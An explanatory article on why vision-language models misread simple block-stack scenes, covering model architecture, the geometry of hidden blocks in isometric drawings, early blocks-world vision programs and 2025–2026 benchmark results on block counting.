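# Why vision-language models misread simple 3D scenes such as block stacks

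## How a vision-language model reads a picture, and what the block task asks

A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Chat assistants that accept photographs run on such models. Many VLMs solve hard problems posed in words but have failed at questions about a drawing of a few toy blocks, such as how many there are, where one of them sits, or what the pile looks like from another side. Researchers like block scenes because few three-dimensional scenes are simpler. Every block is a voxel, a unit cube at whole-number coordinates, and a program that draws the scene can also work out the right answer.

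One such drawing comes from *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a collection of spatial puzzles for VLMs. It shows a stack of equal cubes beside a part of that stack, and the puzzle is to pick the piece that completes the part. The model under test started by counting the cubes in the full stack. It listed the columns from back left to front right, gave them heights of 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, with the remark "only bottom layer" beside the low ones, and reached a total of nine cubes. The addition is correct, but *SpatialViz-Bench* notes beside this passage that the model misidentified most of the heights. These errors are hard to spot from the text alone.

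### From the picture to the answer

A VLM has three main parts. The vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, the connector converts those numbers into a form the language model accepts, and the language model produces the text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this layout for Qwen3-VL, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-VL is a convenient example because Alibaba publishes its design.

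The encoder first cuts the picture into small square patches. In the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to the specifications in *ReLoop-UME* (2026). A drawing of 512 by 512 pixels is therefore split into a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 patches. Suppose the drawing is isometric, meaning a corner view without perspective that foreshortens all three axes equally, and each cube edge is 64 pixels long on the page. A cube with nothing in front of it then has a hexagonal outline 111 pixels wide and 128 high, covering about 10,600 pixels. That equals the area of about 42 patches, or 14 for each of the three visible faces. The patch grid does not line up with the cubes, so many patches contain parts of two faces or of two neighbouring cubes.

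The encoder computes a list of numbers for each patch, and these lists are the visual features. The computation runs through a series of layers, 24 in this model. Information flows between patches in each layer, so the list for a patch on a cube's top face comes to depend on what surrounds it. Each patch's position is its row and column in the flat picture, and no number in the input gives depth.

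Next, the connector reduces the number of lists. In Qwen3-VL, it is a small two-layer network that combines the lists from each two-by-two square of patches into one visual token. A visual token is a list as long as the ones the language model uses for pieces of words, which have 2,048 numbers in the two-billion-parameter version. The 1,024 patches become 256 tokens, each representing a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the cube covers about ten of them. If the drawing were a quarter as wide and a quarter as tall, the cube would cover two thirds of one token.

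Picture size therefore matters, and models handle it differently. In Qwen models since Qwen2-VL, the number of visual tokens increases with the size of the picture (*Not All Error Yields to Scale*, 2026). The older method resizes every picture to one fixed size. The models in *DeepStack* (2024), for example, start with an overall view of 336 by 336 pixels, which yields 576 tokens, and get finer detail from separate crops of a larger version.

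The visual tokens then enter the language model in one sequence with the words of the question. The language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, adds one piece to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Qwen3-VL also has a side route, named after DeepStack, that sends features from several depths of the encoder directly into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that in Qwen's version these extra features come from the same grid of patches, so they add no resolution. The Chinese company StepFun tried the side route for its own model but left it out (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, 2026).

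No step in this chain requires the model to work out the stack in three dimensions. The model generates the answer "9" as it would any other text, and it can get there by carefully counting the cubes in each column or because nine is a likely number for that sort of drawing.

### How the parts get their training

The vision encoder has usually been trained beforehand on pictures with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP were. In the basic method, the encoder reduces each picture in a large batch to one list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for each caption. The training program compares every picture with every caption and adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs get similar lists and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. A caption like "a pile of wooden blocks" does not give the number of blocks, so this training may be one cause of the failures. Some encoders,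 such as Meta's DINOv3, learn from pictures alone. StepFun's engineers compared DINOv3 with a language-aligned encoder and report that it excels at purely visual tasks but made slow progress once joined to a language model. They regard language alignment as a prerequisite for efficient training.

The makers then join the encoder, through the connector, to a language model that has already learned from text, and train the combination on pictures with accompanying text. Much of this material consists of questions and answers. For a picture *v*, a question *q* and a correct answer made of the text pieces *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the training program lowers the quantity

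L = − Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁, *q*, *v*)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each correct piece, given the pieces before it. L is small when the correct text is probable. Only the text of the answer counts here. Suppose the right answer is "9" and the model gives it a probability of one in ten. L is then the same whether the rest of the probability sits on "8" or on "40".

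Developers differ in how much of the joined model they train and how much data they use. DeepStack kept the encoder frozen in some versions and trained it further in very small steps in others. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba started with a trained SigLIP-2 encoder and trained it further on pictures of varying sizes. DeepStack's main models were trained on 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second, while Alibaba's first Qwen-VL was trained on 1.4 billion and 50 million.

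Anyone with access to a trained model's parameters can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one particular task. In *SpatialBlock*, Ryu, Kim and Yang (2026) fine-tune several small VLMs on 15,000 computer-generated block puzzles, using the formula above for the versions that answer directly.

### What the block tasks ask

Questions about block stacks differ a good deal in what they require. We can use the stack that the model described in the *SpatialViz-Bench* puzzle as an example, although the drawing showed a different one. The described stack's height map, a grid giving the number of blocks on each square of the floor, has three rows. From back to front, the rows are 2 2, 2 1 and 1 1. We will also suppose that the upper block on the left square of the middle row is red.

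| Question | Correct answer | What the solver needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many blocks are there? | 9 | The height of every column, though errors can cancel |
| What are the red block's coordinates? | (1, 2, 2): first column from the left, second row from the front, second level | The place of one block |
| What is the whole height map? | 2 2 / 2 1 / 1 1 | The full structure |
| Draw the outline from the right-hand side | Heights of 1, 2 and 2, from left to right | The tallest column in each row |
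| Which of four outlines is the one from the right? | The one with heights 1, 2 and 2 | Enough to rule out three outlines |

Counting is the most familiar of these. In *StateSight* (Lin, 2026), a program generates a height map, draws one isometric picture from it, and adds up the column heights to get the correct total. The total includes hidden blocks, which the solver has to infer. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task with simulated scenes of stacked objects such as factory boxes and soup cans. It takes the task from the Block Counting part of the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children, a standard test of mental ability. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also includes block counting in its test of skills that people acquire in early childhood.

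The total depends on the height of every column, but many different stacks have the same total. A solver who takes one column to be a block too high and another a block too low still gets the correct total of nine. Partly for this reason, Rim and colleagues add nine smaller tasks, most of them counts, and ask each one separately. The example stack has six columns, two layers, and three blocks in its top layer, and none of those numbers requires the complete height map. Their other counts include the blocks in view and the blocks directly under the topmost ones.

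Wording needs care even at this level. For one of the nine, the answer is the number of visible objects that rest directly on a hidden one. That number is easy to confuse with the number of hidden objects, but it is lower wherever one hidden object stands on another. Rim and colleagues report such stacking in 17.9% of their views.

A question about a single block's coordinates covers less of the structure, but it requires an agreed set of axes and a corner to start from. In a transcript in *WM-VLM* (2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B first fixes the axes of an isometric drawing, with x running to the lower right, y to the upper right and z straight up. It later describes one shape as a column of cubes at (0,0,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,2), with another cube, followed by a question mark, at (1,0,1). That last cube hangs on the side of the column with nothing underneath. A height map cannot represent this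 shape because it records only how many blocks stand on each square and cannot mark a gap. A full reconstruction of a shape with overhangs therefore has to list every voxel.

Tasks about other viewpoints often use orthographic views, the flat front, side and top views of an engineering drawing. Producing these takes less information than producing a height map. Removing a block from the back-left column of the example stack reduces the total to eight but leaves the outline from the right unchanged, because the column next to it is still two high. Colour can make the task harder. In a puzzle from *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026), the solver gets a corner view, a top view and a right view of a stack with a few red cubes, and must work out how many red cubes could be visible from the left. This requires building the left view, as a picture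 or a grid of symbols, and separately marking cubes whose colour can't be determined from the given views. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) includes a reverse task, to draw a block shape that has a given top view, for which many different drawings would be correct.

More often the test supplies candidate views and the model picks one. In the "3D Views" task of Chen and colleagues, an arrow marks a direction and the model must choose the option that shows the structure from there. A solver could mentally reconstruct the whole stack and rotate it, but one detail may be enough. If three of the four outlines have the wrong height at the left edge, the solver only needs to check the row of blocks at that edge. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

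Rotation puzzles have a similar loophole. In one from *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), the model must identify which option cannot result from rotating a given stack. If an option had a different number of cubes, the model could rule it out by counting, without rotating anything. Ryu and colleagues also ask what two structures look like when joined, which is close to the completion puzzle in *SpatialViz-Bench*.

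### Scoring, written reasoning and probes

The usual scoring rule is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every part of it is right. Lin's scoring program extracts the number from the response and compares it with the correct total. It gives no partial credit, so if the correct total is nine, answers of ten and forty both score zero. Under the same rule, a height map with six columns fails if one column is wrong.

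Testers also decide whether the model may reason step by step in writing before it answers. If so, it first produces intermediate text, such as the column heights in the *SpatialViz-Bench* puzzle, and each new piece of text becomes part of the input for the next. Many recent models have a setting for this. Lin turned it off in the main runs and limited OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 128 output tokens. In a smaller run, Lin asked for a derivation along with the answer, but cautions that this visible text does not reveal the model's internal process.

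To find out what information the visual features contain, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact such as the number of blocks from those features, while the encoder stays frozen. If the probe predicts the count well for stacks that were not in its training data, the features contain that information, whether or not the VLM uses it in its answers.

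## What a single picture of a block stack determines

A drawing has two dimensions and a block stack has three, so different stacks can produce the same drawing. If those stacks contain different numbers of blocks, "how many blocks are there?" has more than one defensible answer, and a model can be marked wrong for giving one of them. Simple geometry shows when this happens in an isometric drawing.

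### Where a block lands on the page

Each block has coordinates (x, y, z), where x counts squares from the left, y counts rows from the back and z counts levels from the floor. The viewer looks down at the front right corner of the stack, so x and y both increase towards the viewer. In an isometric view, the line of sight follows the direction (1, 1, 1), which makes the same angle with all three axes. The page is perpendicular to that line. On the page, the direction (1, −1, 0) points right and the direction (−1, −1, 2) points up.

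Measuring a block's position along these two directions gives (x − y)/√2 across and (2z − x − y)/√6 up. At this scale a cube edge is about 0.82 of its true length. Enlarging the drawing until every edge has length 1 gives a simpler form:

horizontal position = (x − y) × cos 30°

vertical position = z − (x + y)/2

If each edge is 64 pixels long, moving a block one square to the right shifts its image 55 pixels right and 32 down. Moving it one square forward shifts the image 55 pixels left and 32 down, and raising it one level shifts the image 64 pixels up.

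Adding 1 to all three coordinates doesn't change a block's position in the picture. The horizontal position becomes ((x + 1) − (y + 1)) × cos 30°, which equals (x − y) × cos 30°, and the vertical position becomes (z + 1) − (x + y + 2)/2, which equals z − (x + y)/2. The blocks (x, y, z) and (x + 1, y + 1, z + 1) therefore have the same hexagonal outline in the same place, and the nearer block completely hides the farther one.

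A block can appear high in the picture because it is high up or because it is far back. A lone cube on a blank page would look the same whether it stood on the floor at (1, 1, 1) or hung in the air at (2, 2, 2).

Two columns next to a block can also hide it together. If the columns directly to its right and in front of it both rise at least one level above it, they cover its right and front faces, and each covers half of its top.

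### One tower, three totals

A tower of three blocks stands on the front right square of a two-by-two floor. The squares beside and behind the tower are empty. The remaining square, at the back left, is diagonally behind the tower as the viewer sees it.

The tower's second block, at (2, 2, 2), hides anything at (1, 1, 1), and its third, at (2, 2, 3), hides anything at (1, 1, 2). Only a fourth tower block could completely hide something at (1, 1, 3). The back left square can therefore hold zero, one or two blocks without changing the drawing, so even careful inspection cannot determine whether the total is 3, 4 or 5.

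If the floor extends one more square along the same diagonal, the tower can hide another block there, for a total of up to 6. On a large enough floor, a tower of h blocks can hide up to h − 1 blocks on the first square behind it, h − 2 on the next, and so on, for a total of h(h − 1)/2.

The edge of the floor matters even for a stack with no tall tower in front. The earlier stack of nine blocks has rows 2 2, 2 1 and 1 1, from back to front. The drawing shows the top of every column, so the total is nine if the solver knows that the floor is two squares by three. If the solver doesn't know this, up to three more blocks could be hidden, one on each of the three squares just outside the back left corner, and any total from 9 to 12 would fit the drawing.

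How much the three-block tower hides depends on the camera angle. An isometric camera looks down at about 35 degrees, and at a slightly steeper angle the far corner of a two-block pile behind the tower comes into view. A single block in the same place stays hidden until the angle passes about 55 degrees. Shadows, if drawn, can also give clues.

### Rules that settle the answer

Test makers usually add a rule that narrows the possibilities, most commonly that blocks do not float. *3ViewSense* (Zhan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in the instructions used to generate worked solutions to block-counting questions. In the stack of nine, only seven blocks show any part of a face. The solver can infer the other two because the visible blocks above them need support.

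In the tower example, the rule excludes a block at the second level of the back left square with nothing below it, but the square could still hold a pile of zero, one or two blocks.

Counting the fewest blocks that fit the picture gives a single answer. Rim and colleagues define the total as the visible objects plus the hidden ones needed to support them under gravity, which gives three for the tower. But the question "how many blocks are there?" doesn't specify this rule. Lin's program, which generates a height map and adds up its columns, would also count a two-block pile hidden behind the tower and give five as the correct answer. The two methods agree only if the generator avoids piles that are entirely out of sight.

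A second picture from the opposite corner would expose the pile behind the tower, but a pile with a tall tower between it and each camera would stay hidden. For example, if towers of three blocks stand on the front right and back left squares of a three-by-three floor, and the other squares are empty except perhaps the middle one, a pile of one or two blocks in the middle is invisible from both corners. Totals of 6, 7 and 8 blocks therefore all fit the two pictures. With two pictures, the solver also has to match the blocks in one to the blocks in the other.

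### What three flat views determine

Engineers avoid much of this trouble with orthographic views. For a stack without gaps, the top view shows which squares have blocks on them. The front view shows the height of the tallest column in each front-to-back line of squares, and the side view shows the same for each left-to-right line.

Even these three views can fit more than one stack. When Zhan and colleagues generated OrthoMind-3D, their collection of spatial questions, they found that random stacking often produced such cases, so they kept only stacks that meet a uniqueness condition.

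Write H(x, y) for the number of blocks on a square. Let F be the greatest height in that square's file and S the greatest height in its row. Let F′ and S′ be the same two heights with the square itself left out. The three views determine the whole height map exactly when every occupied square satisfies one of these lines:

- H = 1, and either F = 1 or S = 1
- H > 1, and either H > F′ or H > S′

A single block is safe if its file or its row contains nothing taller than one block. A taller column is safe if it is strictly the tallest in its file or in its row.

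No column can be taller than F or S, so the smaller of those two numbers is the maximum height for each square. When the condition holds, every column is at its maximum, so any other stack with the same views would need a shorter column somewhere. Shortening a column of one block empties its square and changes the top view. Shortening a taller column changes the front or side view, because no other column reaches the full height of its file or row.

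If a square fails the condition, there is always a different stack with the same views. If the square holds one block and its row and file each contain a taller column, adding a second block changes none of the views. If it holds two or more blocks and its row and file each contain another column at least as tall, removing its top block changes none of them. Zhan and colleagues' proof empties the square in the single-block case, which would change the top view, but adding a block instead fixes the proof.

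The height map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) meets the condition. The column of two blocks is the tallest in both its file and its row, and each single block is in a file or row where no column is taller than one block. The views therefore determine the map, and the total is 5 blocks.

In the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), each single block has a column of two in its file and another in its row, so the condition fails. The views show only that all four squares are occupied and that every row and file has a column of two. Seven height maps fit that description. Two of them have 6 blocks, four have 7 and one has 8.

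The uniqueness condition applies to the three flat views, but the VLMs that Zhan and colleagues tested normally received one picture of the scene. An isometric drawing of the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows at least half of every column's top, so the total must be 6 if the floor is known to be two by two, even though the three flat views do not determine it. Conversely, the tower of three passes the condition with zero, one or two blocks behind it, because the top and side views would reveal them, but the isometric drawing is identical in all three cases. A collection filtered by this condition can therefore contain pictures that do not determine their answers.

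### Filtering by drawing the object

A generator can also check the pictures themselves for ambiguity. One such filter works on objects made of 10 to 15 connected cubes, with each object drawn from two opposite sides. It samples alternative objects and discards the original if an alternative has the same two outlines but different orthographic views.

The program then removes the blocks one at a time and measures how much each outline changes. The measure is the area the old and new outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. If removing a block leaves this ratio at 0.9998 or higher in both pictures, the program discards the object, since a solver might have no evidence that the block exists.

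Sampling can miss an alternative that fits. The removal rule may also be too strict, because a visible block can lie entirely inside the outline. In this case, the filter left little ambiguity. A later audit found one object with a block hidden in both pictures, and excluding that object changed no model's accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### Early programs that used explicit geometry

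The first computer scientists who tried to make machines see blocks supplied the missing depth by building assumptions about the scene into their programs. The earliest of these programs comes from Roberts's MIT doctoral thesis, *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (1963). *Model-driven interpretation in intelligent vision systems* (Mackworth, 1976) explains how it worked.

Roberts's software reduced a photograph to a line drawing. A second program tried to match the lines to views of three known solids, a cube, a wedge and a hexagonal prism. It could stretch each solid along its axes, turn it, move it and join it to others. To avoid trying every combination, the program used the arrangement of faces and corners in the drawing to pick a likely solid. It paired at least four corners of that solid with points in the drawing and calculated the transformation that would map the corners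 onto the points. If the fit was poor, it rejected the solid and tried again; otherwise, it deleted the matched lines and went on to the rest.

The calculation also required a known camera, and even then it could not give the object's distance. Roberts obtained the distance by assuming that the object's lowest face lay on the ground. Under the same assumption, a lone cube in an isometric drawing is at (1, 1, 1) rather than floating at (2, 2, 2).

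Guzman (1967), in *Some Aspects of Pattern Recognition by Computer*, addressed scenes in which boxes partly hide one another. His program, Polybrick, worked from a list of corners prepared by hand from the drawing, and it assumed perfect lines and no perspective. It grouped corners by the slopes of their edges, which put corners of parallel boxes in the same group. Within a group, it gave each corner three binary digits, one for each edge direction. Two corners at the ends of the same edge differ in exactly one digit. By checking for this and for whether the corners lined up, the program could match two visible parts of a box when another object hid the part between them.

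Polybrick located boxes in the flat picture but did not work out their depth. When only one corner of an object was visible, the corner could belong to several shapes, and Guzman writes that the program "somewhat arbitrarily" treated it as a box. Given a six-sided prism, the program found two boxes that were not there.

Falk's system INTERPRET, from around 1970, relied on much more prior knowledge. According to Mackworth, it had a list of nine solids of fixed size and the exact position of the ground. It located each object from the one supporting it, working upwards from the table. It then predicted what the drawing should look like and reconsidered an object if the prediction differed too much from the actual drawing. Falk's Stanford dissertation, *Computer Interpretation of Imperfect Line Data as a Three-Dimensional Scene*, shows that for a restricted class of projections, a complete picture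 and the true positions of a few points are enough to locate every visible point, though the result does not extend to hidden points.

In 1971, Huffman and Clowes independently published a method that needed no list of known solids. It labels every line in a drawing as an edge that sticks out, an edge that folds in, or an edge where one surface hides another. The last kind has two versions, depending on which side is nearer, so there are four labels. Three lines meeting in a Y could have 64 combinations of labels, but only five are possible for the simple solids they considered. Each line must also have the same label at both ends. Mackworth regards the method as an important advance, partly because it can return several interpretations of an ambiguous drawing and none for certain impossible ones. An earlier program by Guzman returned only one grouping of the surfaces into bodies, even for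 a drawing that could show a house, a pyramid on a brick or two wedges side by side.

By about 1970 such methods could guide a robot arm. Winston's *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot* describes a machine that viewed an arrangement of blocks through one camera and built a copy from spare parts. The objects had to be white with flat faces, but they could be any size and partly hide one another. Winston's team expected the line-finding program to miss lines, so other parts of the system searched for suspicious shapes, such as a face with an inward bend, and triggered a closer look where a line was probably missing. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* reports that the machine had taken apart a scene of overlapping objects and rebuilt it in mirror image. Ambler's *A Versatile Computer Controlled Assembly System* notes that Hitachi had a program that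 built simple block structures from line drawings.

These programs needed clean scenes and a lot of information in advance, but under those conditions some of them recovered the exact positions of visible blocks from a single picture. They could not detect a block that added no lines to the drawing, because they had nothing to match. A robot could discover such a block while taking the pile apart, but a VLM with only one picture cannot.

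### Which mistakes ambiguity excuses

A model's answer can differ from the answer key and still fit both the picture and the stated rules. For the tower on its two-by-two floor, with a rule against floating blocks, the possible totals are 3, 4 and 5. If the answer key has 3 and a model answers 5, the model may have read the picture correctly and included a hidden pile in its count. An answer of 2 or 7 doesn't match any possible stack. For the stack of nine on a known floor, only a total of 9 fits, so 8 and 10 are both errors.

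A hidden pile affects other tasks besides counting. The outline of the tower scene from the right has a front row three blocks high, but its back row could be zero, one or two blocks high. The height map and the top view are uncertain for the same reason. The drawing does determine how many blocks are in view, how many layers the stack has and what colour the top block is, so ambiguity cannot excuse a mistake on those questions. It also cannot excuse a mistake on a multiple-choice question if only one of the options fits the picture.

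Zhan and colleagues call reasoning from a single image ill-posed because the image leaves the depth of the scene ambiguous. Their results limit how much this ambiguity can explain low scores. On 500 counting questions with one picture each, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct answered 6.2% correctly. A version trained on stacks from the same generator scored 95.0% without external tools. Training could not have produced that score if a large share of the pictures had left several totals about equally likely.

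The result does not prove that 95% of the pictures determine their answers. Training can also teach a model patterns in the generator's scenes, such as how often a pile sits behind a tower, and the model can then often guess a hidden pile correctly. An untrained model hasn't learned these patterns. The wrong answers would be better evidence than an exact-match score alone. Since the generator has every height map, a program can list all the totals that fit each picture and check whether a model's wrong answer is among them.

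## What tests on game scenes and block stacks have found

VLMs have scored anywhere from under 10% to over 90% on block scenes, depending largely on the question. For example, Google's Gemma4-31B correctly judged whether a voxel object fits in a container 91.6% of the time, but gave the right number of blocks for every colour only 7.2% of the time. The tests also differ in their pictures, answer formats and models. All the results below come from models earlier than GPT-6 and Gemini 4. No test maker reports letting a VLM run code or zoom in on a picture.

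### Game scenes

*Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents GameQA, a collection of 158 kinds of question about pictures, based on 30 games. For most games, a language model wrote the program code, and the researchers ran the game to check for errors. A second program then reused this code to create game positions, draw them and fill in question templates, so the correct answers come from the rules of the game. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares, one question asks where the player will be after a given series of moves.

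The test set has 15,047 questions about 8,620 pictures. About 70% of the questions are multiple choice, with seven options on average, and the rest ask for a short answer such as a number or a set of coordinates. Random guessing gets about 12% right.

Tong and colleagues sort the games into four categories, one of which is 3D spatial perception and understanding. They also separate the games they used to train their own models from games they held back. On the 3D training games, people scored 85.2%. The best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 46.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 37.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 32.0%. None of these three had the extra training on games.

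Gemini 2.5 Pro was 38 points behind people in the 3D category, compared with 28 points in pattern matching, 27 in strategic planning and 10 in multi-step reasoning. This suggests that 3D scenes are a particular weakness. The results are more mixed for the games held back from training, where the model was 22 points behind in the 3D category and 34 in strategic planning.

A model's average score over several games does not measure how well it reads a block stack. The game closest to that task is 3D Reconstruction, which presents a partly built voxel structure and target projections, the flat outlines that the finished structure should have. The model has to read both and compare them, and a wrong answer can come from any of these steps. The projections also supply depth information that a single corner view lacks, so the game does not test whether a model can read a stack from one picture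 alone.

### Scores on the block tests

Tests that use only stacked or connected blocks address the problem more directly. Most cover models from 2025 and early 2026. *PolyComp* (Patel, 2026) tests the newest of these models on puzzles where they must choose which two pieces fit together to make a given solid.

The table lists scores for models not trained on the test's own scenes. For multiple-choice tests, it also gives the expected score from random guessing.

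| Test and date | Picture and task | Questions | Model scores | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, May 2025 | Game scenes, 3D category, training games | Mostly multiple choice (guessing: 11.7%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.4%, GPT-4o 32.0% | 85.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, January 2026 | One picture, count the blocks | About 22 | Gemini 3 Pro 20.5%, GPT-5.2 15.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 9.1% | 100% |
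| Zhan and colleagues, 2026 | One picture, count the blocks | 500 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 19.0%, GPT-5 15.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.8% | No score |
| Rim and colleagues, 2026 | One picture, count the stacked objects | 3,000 | Qwen3.5-27B 17.7%, Gemini 3 Pro 14.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 14.1%, GPT-5.4 8.3% | 82.1% |
| Ryu and colleagues, 2026 | Choose a flat view, a turned stack or a combined stack | 600, four options (guessing: 25%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.3%, GPT-5 43.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 36.4% | 95% |
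| Patel, August 2026 | Two views of a solid, choose the two pieces that form it | 120 problems in three layouts, four options (guessing: 25%) | GPT-5.6 Sol 50.0%, Claude Fable 5 39.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 27.5% | No score |
| Counts by colour, October 2026 | Two pictures, count the blocks of each colour | 100 | Gemma4-31B 7.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.0%, GPT-5 3.0% | 93.3% |
| Container fit, October 2026 | Decide whether an object fits in a container | 100, yes or no (guessing: 50%) | Gemma4-31B 91.6%, GPT-5 88.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 88.0% | 73.3% |

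### Counting blocks in one picture

Three groups made their counting questions in different ways, yet their best model scores are similar, at 20.5%, 19.0% and 17.7%. The low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of one collection.

For each of their 22 task types, Chen and colleagues chose four or five example pictures, guided by textbooks and development tests for children, and then searched the web for similar ones. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a full solution for each picture. Two experts then independently reviewed each item, and the question stayed in the test only if they agreed. This review should remove most pictures that people would interpret differently.

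Sixteen adults with university degrees took the full 388-question test and scored 100% on block counting. The best model score on block counting was 20.5%, from Gemini 3 Pro at maximum reasoning effort. The best model score was higher on every other type of task.

There are few block-counting questions, however. The published percentages fit a total of 22, so Gemini 3 Pro got four or five right in an average run, one more than GPT-5.2. The gap between the models and the adults is far too wide to be luck, but the order of the models could easily change with another 22 pictures.

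Chen and colleagues also compared models with children, though not on block counting specifically. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 answered 20 questions of mixed types. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the three-year-olds but about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

Zhan and colleagues used 500 counting questions, enough for a firmer comparison. Each question shows one computer-generated stack of 2 to 38 blocks, and the model must give the exact total. None of the 17 models without training on these stacks scored above 19.0%. The four that specialise in spatial reasoning did no better, scoring from 1.8% to 10.6%.

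Newer and larger models were not clearly better at counting these stacks either. GPT-5 scored 15.8%, the same as the older GPT-4o, and a model from Xiaomi with only seven billion parameters scored 18.2%.

Zhan and colleagues do not report a human score for the test. Even a careful person might not reach 100%, because some of the pictures may not show enough to determine the total. But the model they trained scored 95.0%, which suggests that the highest possible score is far above 19%.

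The same models did much better on simpler counts. When a question specified an attribute such as colour, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 80.2%, and GPT-5's rose from 15.8% to 50.7%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that a colour lets the model pick out and count certain blocks without working out the whole stack. There are also probably fewer blocks to count. With separate objects on a flat floor, Gemini 3 Pro counted correctly in 83.3% of cases and GPT-5 in 64.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, scoring only 26.7% on that task despite having the best score on block stacks.

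Scattered blocks were easier to count than neat stacks. Zhan and colleagues made 235 further counting questions about scenes in a sandbox game engine, where blocks lay scattered at random, and people checked the answers by hand. All seven of the small untrained models tested on these scenes scored higher than they did on the neat stacks. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, for example, scored 21.2% on the scattered blocks and 6.2% on the neat stacks. The scattered blocks may hide one another less, or the scenes may contain fewer blocks.

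### How size and hidden blocks affect the count

Rim and colleagues include a hidden object only if it helps support a visible one, so the rule that objects can't float determines the total number in every stack. The stacks stand on a four-by-four grid and are at most four layers high.

People scored 82.1% at counting the blocks in partly hidden stacks, so the task takes some care even for them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 17.7%. The differences between Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were too small to be statistically reliable.

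The number of objects strongly affects accuracy, but the models fail on most small stacks too. With four to eight objects, people were right 95.5% of the time and the models together 31.5% of the time. With 26 or more, people dropped to 69.1% and the models to 1.0%.

Hidden objects also make the task harder. People's accuracy fell from 91.2% in scenes with no hidden objects to 67.3% in scenes with four or more. Densely filled stacks were easier for both people and models. When a stack is almost a complete box, the solver can calculate the number of objects in the full box and subtract the gaps.

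The type of object made little difference. Rim and colleagues used textured cubes, factory boxes, soup cans and tins of meat, and no untrained model scored above 30% on any of them. So the problem is not limited to plain cubes in schematic drawings.

Changing the answer format did not help much. When Rim and colleagues gave five possible totals, every model scored between 19.5% and 20.7%, about the same as random guessing, while people scored 86.2%. The researchers also asked image-editing models to write the total on the picture. The best, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, was right 14.7% of the time. If the models had computed the right total but failed to express it, at least one of these formats should have clearly improved accuracy.

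Their smaller tasks show that hidden objects are not the only obstacle, because models often fail to count even the objects in plain view. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right number of visible objects in 15.7% of scenes and Qwen3.5-27B in 19.2%, compared with 76.8% for people.

A model can get the smaller tasks right and still get the total wrong. When people had both the visible and the hidden count right, they gave the right total 90.6% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did so 88.9% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 48.0% of the time.

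The errors follow a similar pattern. Rim and colleagues checked how often the error in the total count equalled the sum of the errors in the visible and hidden counts, as it would if the total came from adding those two counts. For example, someone who counts two visible objects too few but gets the hidden ones right would give a total that is two too low. The errors matched in 69.1% of scenes for people, 64.2% for Qwen3.5-27B and 18.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

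Gemini 3 Pro scored only three points below Qwen3.5-27B overall, so models with similar scores can have very different patterns of answers. These patterns do not show how either model reached its total count, because the researchers asked each question separately. A model might, for example, add up column heights to get the total but use another method to count the visible objects.

### Counting the blocks of each colour

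The widest gap between people and models comes from a task in an October 2026 set of 13 tasks. Each object is made of 10 to 15 connected cubes in 4 to 12 colours and is shown in two pictures from opposite sides. The model must count the cubes of each colour in a palette of 12. Scoring is by exact match.

Thirty volunteers each answered one of these questions, and 28 were right (93.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 98%). Among the models, Gemma4-31B, whose parameters anyone can download, scored highest, at 7.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.0%, Gemini 3 Flash 4.0% and GPT-5 3.0%, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 1.0%, all with high reasoning effort.

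Strict scoring explains part of this result. Twelve smaller models, answering without written reasoning, gave the right number for 32.5% of the colours in an object. If mistakes on different colours were independent, a model with that accuracy would get every colour right about once in 90 attempts for a four-colour object and about once in 8,000 for an eight-colour object.

But the individual counts were also poor. These models were off by an average of 0.80 cubes per colour. Always guessing each colour's average count, without looking at the pictures, would have given an average error of 0.69 cubes. Five of the twelve models did better than that.

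When the testers asked a separate question for each of the 12 colours, the accuracy for colours in the object was 33.2%, almost the same as before. When they combined the 12 answers, no model got a single object completely right.

Confusion between similar colours accounts for a small share of the errors. Qwen3.5-27B often mixed up gold and yellow, but treating them as one colour only raised its score from 3.0% to 6.0%.

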